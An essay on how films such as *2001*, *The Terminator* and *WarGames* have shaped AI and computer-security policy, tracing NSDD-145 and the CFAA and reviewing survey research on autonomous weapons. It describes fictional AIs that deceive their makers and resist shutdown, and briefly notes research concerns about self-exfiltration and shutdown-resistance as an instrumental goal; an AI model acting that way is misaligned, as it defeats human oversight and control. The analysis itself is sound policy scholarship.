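# Films, stories and AI policy: where fictional pictures of dangerous AI mislead lawmakers and where they help

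## Three pictures from fiction, and how to trace them in the record

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. People imagined such machines long before anyone could build one. In Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices, who serve him faithfully. The machines that modern audiences know best, from films, are less faithful. Since the 1980s, some lawmakers have cited these films in hearings and debates and, by a few accounts, drawn on them in decisions about real computer systems.

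Three ideas about dangerous AI reach most people through fiction. One is the *hidden AI*, which exists unseen in networks, buildings or devices, so that nobody can locate it. Another is the *off-switch*, a single control that ends the danger once somebody reaches it. Journalists and campaigners usually call it a "kill switch", while legal texts tend to use other words, such as "shutdown". The last is the *resentful machine*, which is sentient (it can have experiences that feel good or bad) and turns on its makers out of anger, fear or a wish for freedom. Finding out whether these pictures have changed any law takes a different kind of evidence from judging how well they match the ways AI could really cause large-scale harm.

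### Where the pictures come from

The resentful machine is the oldest of the three pictures, though its first example was a living creature. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes the creature and abandons it, and it takes revenge. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which Britain's national academy of science produced with a Cambridge research centre, treats the novel as the model for later tales of rebellion. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and wipe out humanity. The rebellion in *Ex Machina* (2014) is smaller. An entrepreneur brings in an employee to test how human his robot Ava seems, and Ava makes the employee fall in love with her, fools both men and escapes.

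The classic off-switch scene is in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Two astronauts suspect HAL 9000, the computer that runs their spaceship, of a mistake and talk about disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips and starts killing the crew. The only survivor climbs into the machine's core and shuts it down by pulling out its modules one by one. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same story, HAL kills because its orders conflict. It must report information accurately but also hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts, and with the crew dead it would no longer have to lie. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), there is no working off-switch. The US government hands its nuclear weapons to a supercomputer built to prevent war, and puts it inside a mountain with its own reactor so that no enemy can disable it. Colossus takes over the world to prevent war, and its designers find that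 they cannot disable it either.

Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, is the best-known hidden AI, but it became one only gradually. In the first two films (1984 and 1991), it is a military computer network that starts a nuclear war. In the third (2003), the heroes set out to destroy its core and learn that it has none. Skynet is software running on thousands of computers, according to the plot summary on the fan-written Terminator Wiki's *Terminator 3* page. When people try to switch Skynet off, it also sees them as a threat and fights back, so it fits all three pictures.

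The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the same review, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat from Japanese fiction. Intelligent machines more often appear as friends or tools in Japanese stories.

### Models, weights and agents

Comparing these stories with real systems requires a few terms. An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*. A training process adjusts the weights automatically, over an enormous number of examples, until the outputs are good enough to use. *Inference* means running the trained model to produce outputs. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software over many steps with little human input. For example, it might search the web, write some code, run it, read the error message and try again.

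A model's weights are data, so anyone with access can copy them, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. This makes HAL's shutdown in *2001* a poor guide. HAL sits in one room, while a commercial model runs as many copies at once, often in several data centres, so pulling the modules out of one machine stops only the copies on that machine. Stories in which a hidden AI seems to need no hardware are also misleading, because a large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, which draws power and has an owner who pays the bill. Researchers do take seriously the possibility of *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights to computers that its developer does not control. They use the term *loss of control* for cases where an AI system pursues aims its operators did not set and the operators cannot readily stop it.

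### A threat model in five parts

People in computer security use the term *threat model* for an account of how a harm could come about. A usable one covers what acts, what makes it act, what it must be able to do, by what route the harm arrives and where somebody can stop it. Most films contain enough plot to fill in all five, and Skynet fills them in like this:

| Part | Skynet in the first two films |
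|---|---|
| What acts | A computer network that a contractor builds for US strategic defence |
| What makes it act | It becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it decides that all humans are a threat |
| What it must be able to do | Launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, and predict how Russia will respond |
| Route of the harm | A strike on Russia, Russian retaliation, then machines that hunt the survivors |
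| Where it can be stopped | In the laboratory, before the system exists; the attempted shutdown comes too late and sets off the attack |

The entries vary widely in quality, and the one for the cause is the weakest. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, and everything follows from that moment. The technical account of loss of control does not depend on such a moment. Staying in operation is useful for almost any aim, so a system could resist shutdown without being aware of anything.

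The entry on abilities is much better, but hardly anyone quotes it. Skynet can launch the missiles because people gave it control of them. In *Terminator 2*, Congress passes a bill to fund the system, which then goes online and removes human decisions from strategic defence. A legislature could reject such a bill without taking a view on machine consciousness. But audiences remember the chase that fills most of the film, and the bill gets only a few lines of dialogue.

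### The case against reasoning from stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, made the best-known objection to thinking about AI through films. He first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. He set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

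Yudkowsky grants that nobody who mentions *The Matrix* claims it is true, but he thinks such films can still mislead because a good story need not be a probable one. In an example he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no successor, may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but it would make a dull film. Yudkowsky thinks that even a виewer who tried to correct for this would fall short, because a story does not assign probabilities to its events. An author cannot give the hero a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. The author has to choose one, and each further choice makes the whole sequence less likely. Ten independent details that are each 80 per cent likely have only about an 11 per cent chance of all being right.

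He also explains this in terms of bits of evidence, where one bit rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking out one possibility from 2<sup>100</sup> therefore takes 100 bits, and after the first 98 only four candidates remain. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to get a possibility onto the shortlist. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one possibility without any of that evidence. A committee that opens a hearing on whether a machine might wake up and hate us could make much the same mistake. Its members could reach a sound "no" and never consider the other ways things could go wrong.

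People can also remember fiction as if it were history. Yudkowsky noticed people answering "suppose we build a very smart AI" with "but didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", in the tone they would use for an event in another country's past. He made the same mistake himself. While arguing about brain implants, he indignantly defended the abilities of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by pointing out that the man had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

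All this is argument and anecdote. Yudkowsky asks how far a two-hour film shifts anyone's judgement but does not measure it, and the survey experiments that come closest to measuring it concern autonomous weapons.

Researchers who study fiction have reached similar conclusions. Isabella Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that the wish to tell a dramatic story leads writers to a certain kind of machine, usually a humanoid robot or an almighty system. This reverses the usual explanation, that the technology gives rise to the dramatic stories. Money also helps to keep the choice narrow, and the Royal Society report quotes the director Lana Wachowski on how studios approve films because they resemble past films. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified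 four hopes, each with a matching fear. The pair closest to the resentful machine is the hope that AI will give us power over others and the fear that it will turn against us, which they call "uprising".

That fear has reached the public in some form. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots* (2019). Of the respondents who had heard of AI, 44 per cent recognised the uprising narrative, 30 per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. But the survey's wording was mild. A person could agree that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us" without expecting anger, revolt or robots.

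The Royal Society report warns that false fears can draw attention away from problems that make poor stories, such as fragile digital infrastructure, biased automated decisions and the loss of privacy. It adds that governments may over-regulate, or spend time on things that will never need regulating. These worries are reasonable, but they come from four workshops with about 150 experts, and the passage on policymakers gives no example of an AI rule that a story made worse.

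The critics agree that films mislead people about AI but disagree about what the films distract them from. Yudkowsky wants people to stop picturing robot armies so that they can think about an intelligence far beyond their own. Hermann wants them to notice governments and companies using AI to score, nudge and watch them. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) goes further and traces the idea of AI as a threat to human existence back to fiction that people took literally. Some of these judgements are dated. The Royal Society's 2018 report described the subjects of most AI narratives as either a very small part of current research or decades, if not centuries, away, but it was published before there were agents that write and run their own code.

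### When a picture helps

Fiction may still help planners, because they rely on precedent and a new technology may have none. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner points out that history offers very few examples of world-ending events, and fewer still that came from a new technology, so experts as well as the public turn to invented ones. He is surprised that they don't do so more often. The novelist Chen Qiufan, quoted in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), says speculative stories can serve as a warning. The stories don't have to be about killer robots. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) used a review of almost 100 recent works, along with interviews and a workshop, to look for themes relevant to the near future.

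Fear can be useful too. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops thought frightening visions of nuclear power had helped make the industry care about safety early on. Those visions drew on the bombing of Hiroshima, though, while frightening visions of AI have drawn mostly on films.

The reply and the objection are more compatible than they seem. A story can alert someone to a possibility they would otherwise have missed, but it isn't evidence that the possibility is real, so somebody still has to check. If an official sees a film and then asks an engineer about it, the film has done some good, even if its plot is absurd. If the official takes the answer from the film instead, it has probably done harm.

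A fictional picture helps lawmakers if it directs their attention to a cause, route or control point that is also in the technical account. It misleads them if it points to the wrong one, leaves out the main one, or distracts from a more likely harm. The same picture can do both. Skynet helps lawmakers who conclude that humans should keep the decision to launch, but it misleads those who conclude that the danger begins with self-awareness. A law that applied only to self-aware machines would not cover an unaware system that did the same damage.

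The part about likelier harms is the hardest to apply, because Hermann and Yudkowsky would fill it in differently and neither is unreasonable. Causes, routes and control points are easier to settle. Whether a particular switch would stop a particular system is mostly an engineering question, and people with opposite views on whether AI will end the world can agree on the answer. Dates also matter, because a picture that had no technical counterpart in 1984 may have one now, and it would be unfair to fault a legislator for not foreseeing that.

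### Four kinds of trace

A story can stand in a public record in four ways, and they support very different conclusions.

The strongest is *attested influence*, where a participant reports, or a document records, that a story affected a decision. An account from somebody who was in the room is better evidence than one from a journalist who heard about it later, and a memo from that week is better than an anecdote retold for thirty years. Even good testimony usually shows only that the story prompted a question or sped something up, and rarely that the policy would have been different without it.

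Much more often, a speaker uses a story as an *illustration*, to explain a concern they already hold. Drezner gives the example of the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who drew on both *Jurassic Park* and real virus research when he warned in the *Financial Times* about companies racing to build "God-like AI". No reader would conclude that Hogarth got the worry from the film. To tell illustration from influence, a researcher needs some sign that the concern came first, such as an earlier bill, speech or briefing. Without one, it is impossible to tell from the citation alone which it was.

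A story serves as a *foil* when the speaker cites it to say that the real problem is different. The House of Lords committee on AI did this in 2018, when it called AI in popular culture "light-years away from the often more complex and mundane reality" (quoted in Hermann). The evidence for a foil is the speaker's own words, including whatever they name as the real problem. A foil can still do some harm. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone who wanted to wreck the debate could hardly do better than to make everyone begin by refuting *Terminator*.

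The weakest trace is *resemblance*, where a legal text matches a fictional picture but nothing in the record links the two. A clause that requires a shutdown control may look like the end of *2001*, but factories had emergency stop buttons before the film came out in 1968, and whoever drafted the clause may have been thinking of those. Resemblance can justify a search for testimony, drafts or correspondence, but it can't replace them.

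A story can almost certainly influence a law without anyone mentioning it. The Royal Society report describes two ways: policymakers may absorb a narrative themselves, or they may respond to it because it resonates with the public. A legislator who answers worried letters from constituents might never have seen the film that prompted them. Transcripts also leave out most of what staff and drafters say to each other, and a member who wants to look serious about technology has a reason to avoid mentioning the Terminator in a speech.

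The British survey suggests that people may have a picture from fiction in mind without citing its source. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 answered in their own words. A quarter (156) mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction of any kind. Two named *The Terminator*, and six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps partly because of its title. The researchers considered 14 answers too few to show whether films shape the public's view, and the robots could have come from news photographs or robot vacuum cleaners. Still, if so few people name a film when describing AI, a committee transcript that mentions no film is weak evidence of what its members had in mind.

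When nobody involved in a policy has mentioned a story, the story may still have influenced them, but the lack of a mention is not evidence that it did. A shutdown clause, for example, does not by itself show that Stanley Kubrick's work influenced the people who wrote it. In such cases we can report only a resemblance, however close.

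## WarGames and US computer security policy, 1983 to 1986

*WarGames* (1983) has a better-documented effect on US policy than any other film about a dangerous computer. Its teenage hero, David Lightman, sets his home computer to dial one phone number after another to find a games company. One of the machines that answers belongs to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the continent. David asks it to play "Global Thermonuclear War". The machine, WOPR, does not distinguish the game from a real war and comes close to launching the US nuclear arsenal.

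We would now call WOPR an AI, but the policies that followed the film did not deal with AI. Officials focused on how outsiders could reach a computer by phone line.

### From Camp David to a presidential directive

Ronald Reagan saw the film through a family friendship with Lawrence Lasker, who wrote it with Walter Parkes. Lasker's parents had hosted the Reagans at dinner parties when he was a boy. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls phoning Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

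The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, describes what happened next, drawing on interviews with participants and papers in the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He retold the film's plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than the president thought. On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a national policy on the security of telecommunications and computers.

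The start of this story is well supported. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was at the screening, confirms in MEL Magazine that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress. But Weinberg remembers it as a film about nuclear weapons. He says Nancy Reagan broke the silence at the end by asking whether it could really happen, and he took her to mean a computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. Vessey's answer was about people breaking into computers. Reagan's question could have referred to either danger, so he may have asked about one and received an answer about the other.

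What happened between Vessey's answer and the directive is less certain. Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off the memos and studies that ended in NSDD-145, and the timing fits. A cover note dated 7 September 1983 is filed with the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive. It records that a National Security Council staffer had convened a small working group, which first met on 29 August, to rewrite PD-24, a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The note describes the addition of computers as a significant change. One would expect that change if Reagan's question had mattered, but the note mentions neither the question nor the film.

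The computer provisions then nearly disappeared. In CIA papers from that winter (CIA, 1983), an official wrote that the agency's deputy director had got computer security removed from the draft. In February 1984 the official learned that a new NSA draft contained everything the CIA had opposed. The official did not record anyone in the dispute appealing to the president's interest in computer security, and the NSA's wish to cover computers as well as phone lines would explain the drafts about as well as the president's interest would.

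The signed text doesn't establish the film's influence either. In the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the main adversaries are foreign nations, which already use the technology "extensively", followed by terrorists and criminals. It doesn't mention teenagers or missile launches. There is good testimony that the film prompted the president's question, and reasonable but second-hand testimony that the question led to the directive. Nobody has shown that the government would have left computers out of the new policy without the film. The evidence is much the same for the later story about Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible*.

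Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had worried about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with the right skills could get into a shared network and roam around in it. More than a decade later, Lasker and Parkes asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He told them that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a way in. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's, according to Kaplan. The Pentagon could have learned anything it learned from the film directly from Ware, but the film prompted the president to ask about the problem.

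### The hacker and the film clip

Congress held three days of hearings on the subject that autumn, chaired by Dan Glickman, a Democrat from Kansas. The House Committee on Science and Technology summarised them in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). The members watched a short clip from *WarGames* that illustrated how easily an outsider could get into a computer. The first witness, on 26 September 1983, was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee. The group had reportedly entered several systems, including those at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital. At Los Alamos, hackers had created an account to get back in and named it "Joshua", after the password in the film.

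Patrick's testimony was more useful than the clip. In the film, David gets into his school's computer with a stolen password, and into WOPR by researching its designer and guessing the name of his dead son. Patrick described a more ordinary weakness. Manufacturers delivered machines with standard passwords printed in the manuals, and many customers, including Los Alamos, had not changed them. He told the members that fixing this required common sense, not million-dollar security measures. Ware, who testified in October, added that most systems let callers guess passwords indefinitely, when they could simply disconnect anyone who failed three or five times.

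Two answers at the hearings supported the case for a criminal law. Representative Bill Nelson asked Patrick when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, and Patrick replied, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." When Glickman asked whether deliberately entering somebody else's computer was a federal crime, the FBI's witness said not necessarily, if the intruder did no damage and took no information.

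The subcommittee found that people with authorised access posed the greatest threat, despite the media attention given to outside hackers. Donn Parker, who had collected some 1,100 cases of computer crime at the research institute SRI, listed a $21.3 million bank embezzlement and an airliner crash that killed 257 people, which he blamed on criminal negligence in programming a navigation computer. Neither case required an outside hacker. The members asked for a national commission, better training and stricter clearance of staff. They had watched WarGames but considered more than the threat it depicted, and they had other material to draw on, including a 241-page overview of computer security that the Congressional Research Service had finished four months before the film opened.

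### From the 1984 law to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

*WarGames* also features in the history of the main US law against hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says in MEL Magazine that committees screened clips from the film while Congress was working on its first anti-hacking provisions, and that someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. In its report on the bill (H.R. Rep. 98-894), the House Judiciary Committee praised the film more narrowly. It called the film realistic about how a personal computer could dial numbers automatically and gain access to other machines, but did not say the same of the nuclear war plot.

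Congress passed a version of these provisions in October 1984 as part of a much larger crime bill. They made it a felony to obtain classified information by entering a computer without authorisation, and created lesser offences covering financial records and government computers. In 1986 Congress rewrote and extended them as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, adding offences for fraud, damage and trading in passwords.

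Popular accounts tend to blur the order of *WarGames* and the computer crime bills. The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* says six anti-hacking bills began moving through Congress in 1983 after the film's release, while the administration demanded laws against the risks it showed. *Attacks on computers*, a 1984 paper from Los Alamos, also counts six House bills, but over a session that had begun in January. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on an earlier bill by Representative Bill Nelson, held in September 1982, more than eight months before *WarGames* was released. By 1986 the argument rested on other evidence too. The U.S. Senate's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the committee report on that year's bill, draws on an American Bar Association survey of computer crime.

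The bill that became the 1984 law came before *WarGames*, so the film illustrated the law rather than prompted it. The film may well have helped the bill to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* reports that only 8 per cent of US households had a computer in 1984, and many voters would have had no other idea of what a hacker did. Nobody has measured that effect, though.

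### What the film got right

WarGames was right that outsiders could reach important computers by telephone. One of the script's advisers, the hacker David Scott Lewis, had dialled numbers at random to find them. The film was also right that passwords were weak, though it overstated how much work it took to find one. It was right that the top of the military had not thought about the problem, since Vessey had to go away and ask. People lower down had thought about it, and the Pentagon's Computer Security Center was already writing standards for manufacturers.

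WarGames left out the two most important kinds of intruder, insiders and foreign intelligence services. Foreign intelligence services were the reason for Latham's alarming answer. Kaplan reports that Latham knew the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that those countries could some day do the same to the United States. Ware told Glickman's subcommittee that a bank mostly had to fear its own staff, while the military faced the full technical resources of major powers. A president who pictured a bored schoolboy would have understood how an intruder could get in, but would have been wrong about which intruders mattered most.

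The film is least reliable on how a war might start. NORAD warned of attacks but did not command the missiles, so an intruder in its systems could not have launched any. The real scares did not involve hackers. In November 1979 a training scenario got into NORAD's live system and put a Soviet attack on the screens. On 26 September 1983, coincidentally the day Patrick testified, Soviet satellites reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show Reagan weighing intelligence reports on that year's war scare and wondering whether the Soviets were "scared of us". The film does include false warnings, and its general holds back from retaliating against an attack that exists only on WOPR's displays.

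### The machine that is unsafe to unplug

The film's account of the machine has aged better than its account of the war. As with Skynet, people gave WOPR control of the missiles, in this case after too many officers refused to turn their launch keys in a test. Once it has started a game, WOPR keeps trying to win, without malice, even after David hangs up. It needs a launch code to win, so it tries to find one. Getting the code is close to what researchers call an *instrumental goal*, something useful for almost any aim.

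The officers first want to unplug WOPR. The engineer in charge tells them that this won't work, because the computers in the missile silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD, then carry out their last instructions and launch.

Unlike HAL in *2001*, WOPR does not resist shutdown, and people could stop it by pulling the plug. The danger is that the silos are designed to launch their missiles if the signal stops. A dead man's handle on a train applies the brakes if the driver lets go, which is the safe outcome. Missile forces have a reason to make a lost signal trigger a launch instead, because an enemy would probably attack the headquarters first. The Soviet Union put a system with some of this logic, Perimeter, into service in the mid-1980s, although by most accounts people in a bunker still had to make the launch.

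In such a design, the useful place to intervene is the silos' default response, which somebody has to change before the emergency. What connected machines do when a system stops responding also matters for any other system they depend on, including those that would fall under the shutdown duties in current bills. David instead gets WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner and abandons the war, a good ending for the film but not one that anybody could plan on.

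There is no sign that the scene influenced any official in the 1980s. The closest evidence is a conversation before filming with General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD. He told the writers that he liked their message about keeping humans in the loop, because the Defense Department was always pressing him to remove them to speed things up. He already held that view, so the writers either got it from him or shared it.

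### The costs, and the film's share of them

NSDD-145 made the director of the NSA "national manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers, with the power to approve standards. This gave a military intelligence agency a say over civilian systems, and the first objections came from inside the government. In the CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, officials doubted whether a military agency could properly pursue the draft's goals for private systems and wanted the Attorney General to look at it. Another CIA paper advised removing the NSA director's new role, but the final directive kept it.

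National Security Decision Directive 145 offers private firms encouragement, advice and assistance, and it bars the NSA from examining another department's facilities without permission. That is milder than Kaplan's description of it as putting the NSA in charge of all the nation's computers, "government, business and personal". The government's auditors at GAO called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). But Representative Jack Brooks of Texas worried about its reach. In October 1986 a further order, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), applied it to federal information that was not secret. Brooks sponsored a law to override the directive, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave a civilian agency, the National Bureau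 of Standards, responsibility for standards on unclassified federal systems. National Security Directive 42, which the first President Bush signed in July 1990, replaced Directive 145, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

Very little of this dispute comes from the film, in which the NSA plays no part. The agency wrote the early draft of the directive, and Latham, the directive's main author, was a former NSA analyst. At most, *WarGames* gave the NSA an opportunity to use a draft it already had.

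The 1986 act has drawn longer and harsher criticism. Lawyers and digital-rights campaigners have complained for years that it is vague and far too broad. They most often cite the case of Aaron Swartz, a programmer who downloaded academic articles in bulk from the database JSTOR. BRG's *Nervous System* recounts that JSTOR declined to press charges, but prosecutors went ahead, and Swartz faced up to 35 years in prison before taking his own life. A bill to narrow the act, "Aaron's Law", failed.

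Much of the breadth of US computer crime law is hard to blame on *WarGames*. The film taught Congress to fear clever young men with computers, but the 1984 law was narrow, and Congress kept widening it later. The 1996 amendments, which the Senate Judiciary Committee presented as closing gaps, extended the law to almost any computer with an internet connection. Some of the worst trouble also came from the words "exceeds authorized access", which concern insiders, a group *WarGames* left out. Prosecutors used the clause against people who had permission to use a computer but used it for the wrong purpose. The Supreme Court narrowed that reading in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money.

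A fairer complaint is that a story about an intruder encourages lawmakers to pass a law punishing intruders rather than one that fixes weak security. Congress passed such a law within about a year of Patrick's testimony. Patrick himself had suggested changing the default passwords printed in the manual, but legislation on that problem took much longer. California's law against shared default passwords on connected devices came into force in 2020.

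## The Terminator and the debate on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners and newspapers call such weapons "killer robots", and the articles often carry a picture of the Terminator, the metal skeleton that Skynet sends to hunt people. *WarGames* influenced policy through one president's question, but if the *Terminator* films have affected weapons policy, they have probably done so less directly, by frightening the public.

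Many people suspect that the *Terminator* films have made the public more afraid of autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, wonders in a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) whether we would fear lethal machines at all if James Cameron had not made the films. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) records that the writer Joshua Foust attributed part of the concern to American science fiction. Political scientists have tested parts of this claim about what causes public opinion.

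### Testing the label and the films

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons soon after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55 per cent opposed the weapons, including nearly 40 per cent who opposed them strongly, and 53 per cent supported the campaign. Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about "fully autonomous weapons", but the wording barely changed their answers. Carpenter concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the label, although the label seems to affect press coverage.

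Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, thought context mattered more than this suggested. In his own experiment, which he defends in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), support for the weapons rose when the question presented them as more necessary. Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. If she had described weapons that turned on their masters, she wrote, he would have been the first to object. They disagreed about which answers count as the public's real opinion, but a scenario can evidently change people's answers, so testing a two-word label may not show how a two-hour film affects them.

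Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then asked about films directly, in an experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, several of them with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected their views.

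Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect in the sample as a whole, the two researchers explain on Good Authority, a site by political scientists for general readers. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the gap grew when the film questions came first. This was true only of the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

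Devoted science fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, but they may also differ in age, politics or how much they read about technology, and any of these could explain the gap. Fans who had just been asked about films were even more opposed. This is better evidence that the films had an effect, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. However, it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are large.

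The experiment found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. With roughly 500 people in each half, answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about six percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment also measured only the effect of reminding people of films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films. Nearly everyone in both halves of Young and Carpenter's sample had probably seen a killer robot on screen long before the survey. If *The Terminator* had frightened most of the country years earlier, a few questions about films might not add much, and the two halves would look the same.

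### Later experiments

For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Each person was also randomly assigned to read a hopeful sentence about AI solving problems, a warning that it could end humanity, both, or neither. Independently of the text, each person saw Apple's Siri logo and an Amazon smart speaker, two friendly robots, no picture at all, or the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it.

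The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they had a small one in combination with the texts. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron beside the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and the speaker beside the hopeful sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with AI need text to understand what a picture implies. If so, a picture of the Terminator beside an article may strengthen a warning already in the text, but it will have little effect by itself.

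The same group went back to its respondents later in 2020. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that science fiction viewing was related to changes in support for AI only in combination with other habits, such as following technology news. Fans of the genre are also not consistently hostile to new technology. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets* and found that those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of copying human minds into computers. In another survey, of 1,035 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI-made art, but also more likely to expect it to take artists' jobs.

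Whole stories may have larger effects than logos and reminders. PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence* summarises three experiments in which dystopian fiction increased support for radical and even violent political action. Those stories were not about AI policy, though, and *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) still describes the effects of dystopian AI stories on the public as under-researched. The paper distinguishes what people can imagine from what they think likely. A film could easily change the first without changing the second, and most of these surveys would not detect that change.

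The latest evidence hints that fear of AI can make people think of films, as well as the reverse. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested warnings about catastrophic AI on focus groups. The researchers unexpectedly found that they needed an example of real harm to make such risks plausible. When they added a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, participants started naming films, including *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*. The incident seems to have brought the films to mind, but there was no control group, and the researchers point out that their own script had used the words "science fiction" and "Hollywood".

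Together, these results make it unlikely that a mention of killer robots or a picture of Skynet shifts most people's opinions much. They cannot show what the public would think if the films had never existed.

### From RoboCop to Geneva

American legislators bring up the Terminator too, but the longest argument about it has been among diplomats and the groups that lobby them. Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). The campaigners did use films. In 2014 Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". But Human Rights Watch had published its case against autonomous weapons in 2012, so the post used the film to illustrate a position the campaign already held.

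Governments that want autonomous weapons also tell stories about them. Researchers who read states' statements to the UN talks between 2014 and 2022 found what they call "machine guardians", weapons that would protect people, carry out human commands and shoot with superhuman accuracy. In the second *Terminator* film, a reprogrammed Terminator likewise guards a boy and obeys him. Because the films can support either side, it is harder to blame them for one side's position.

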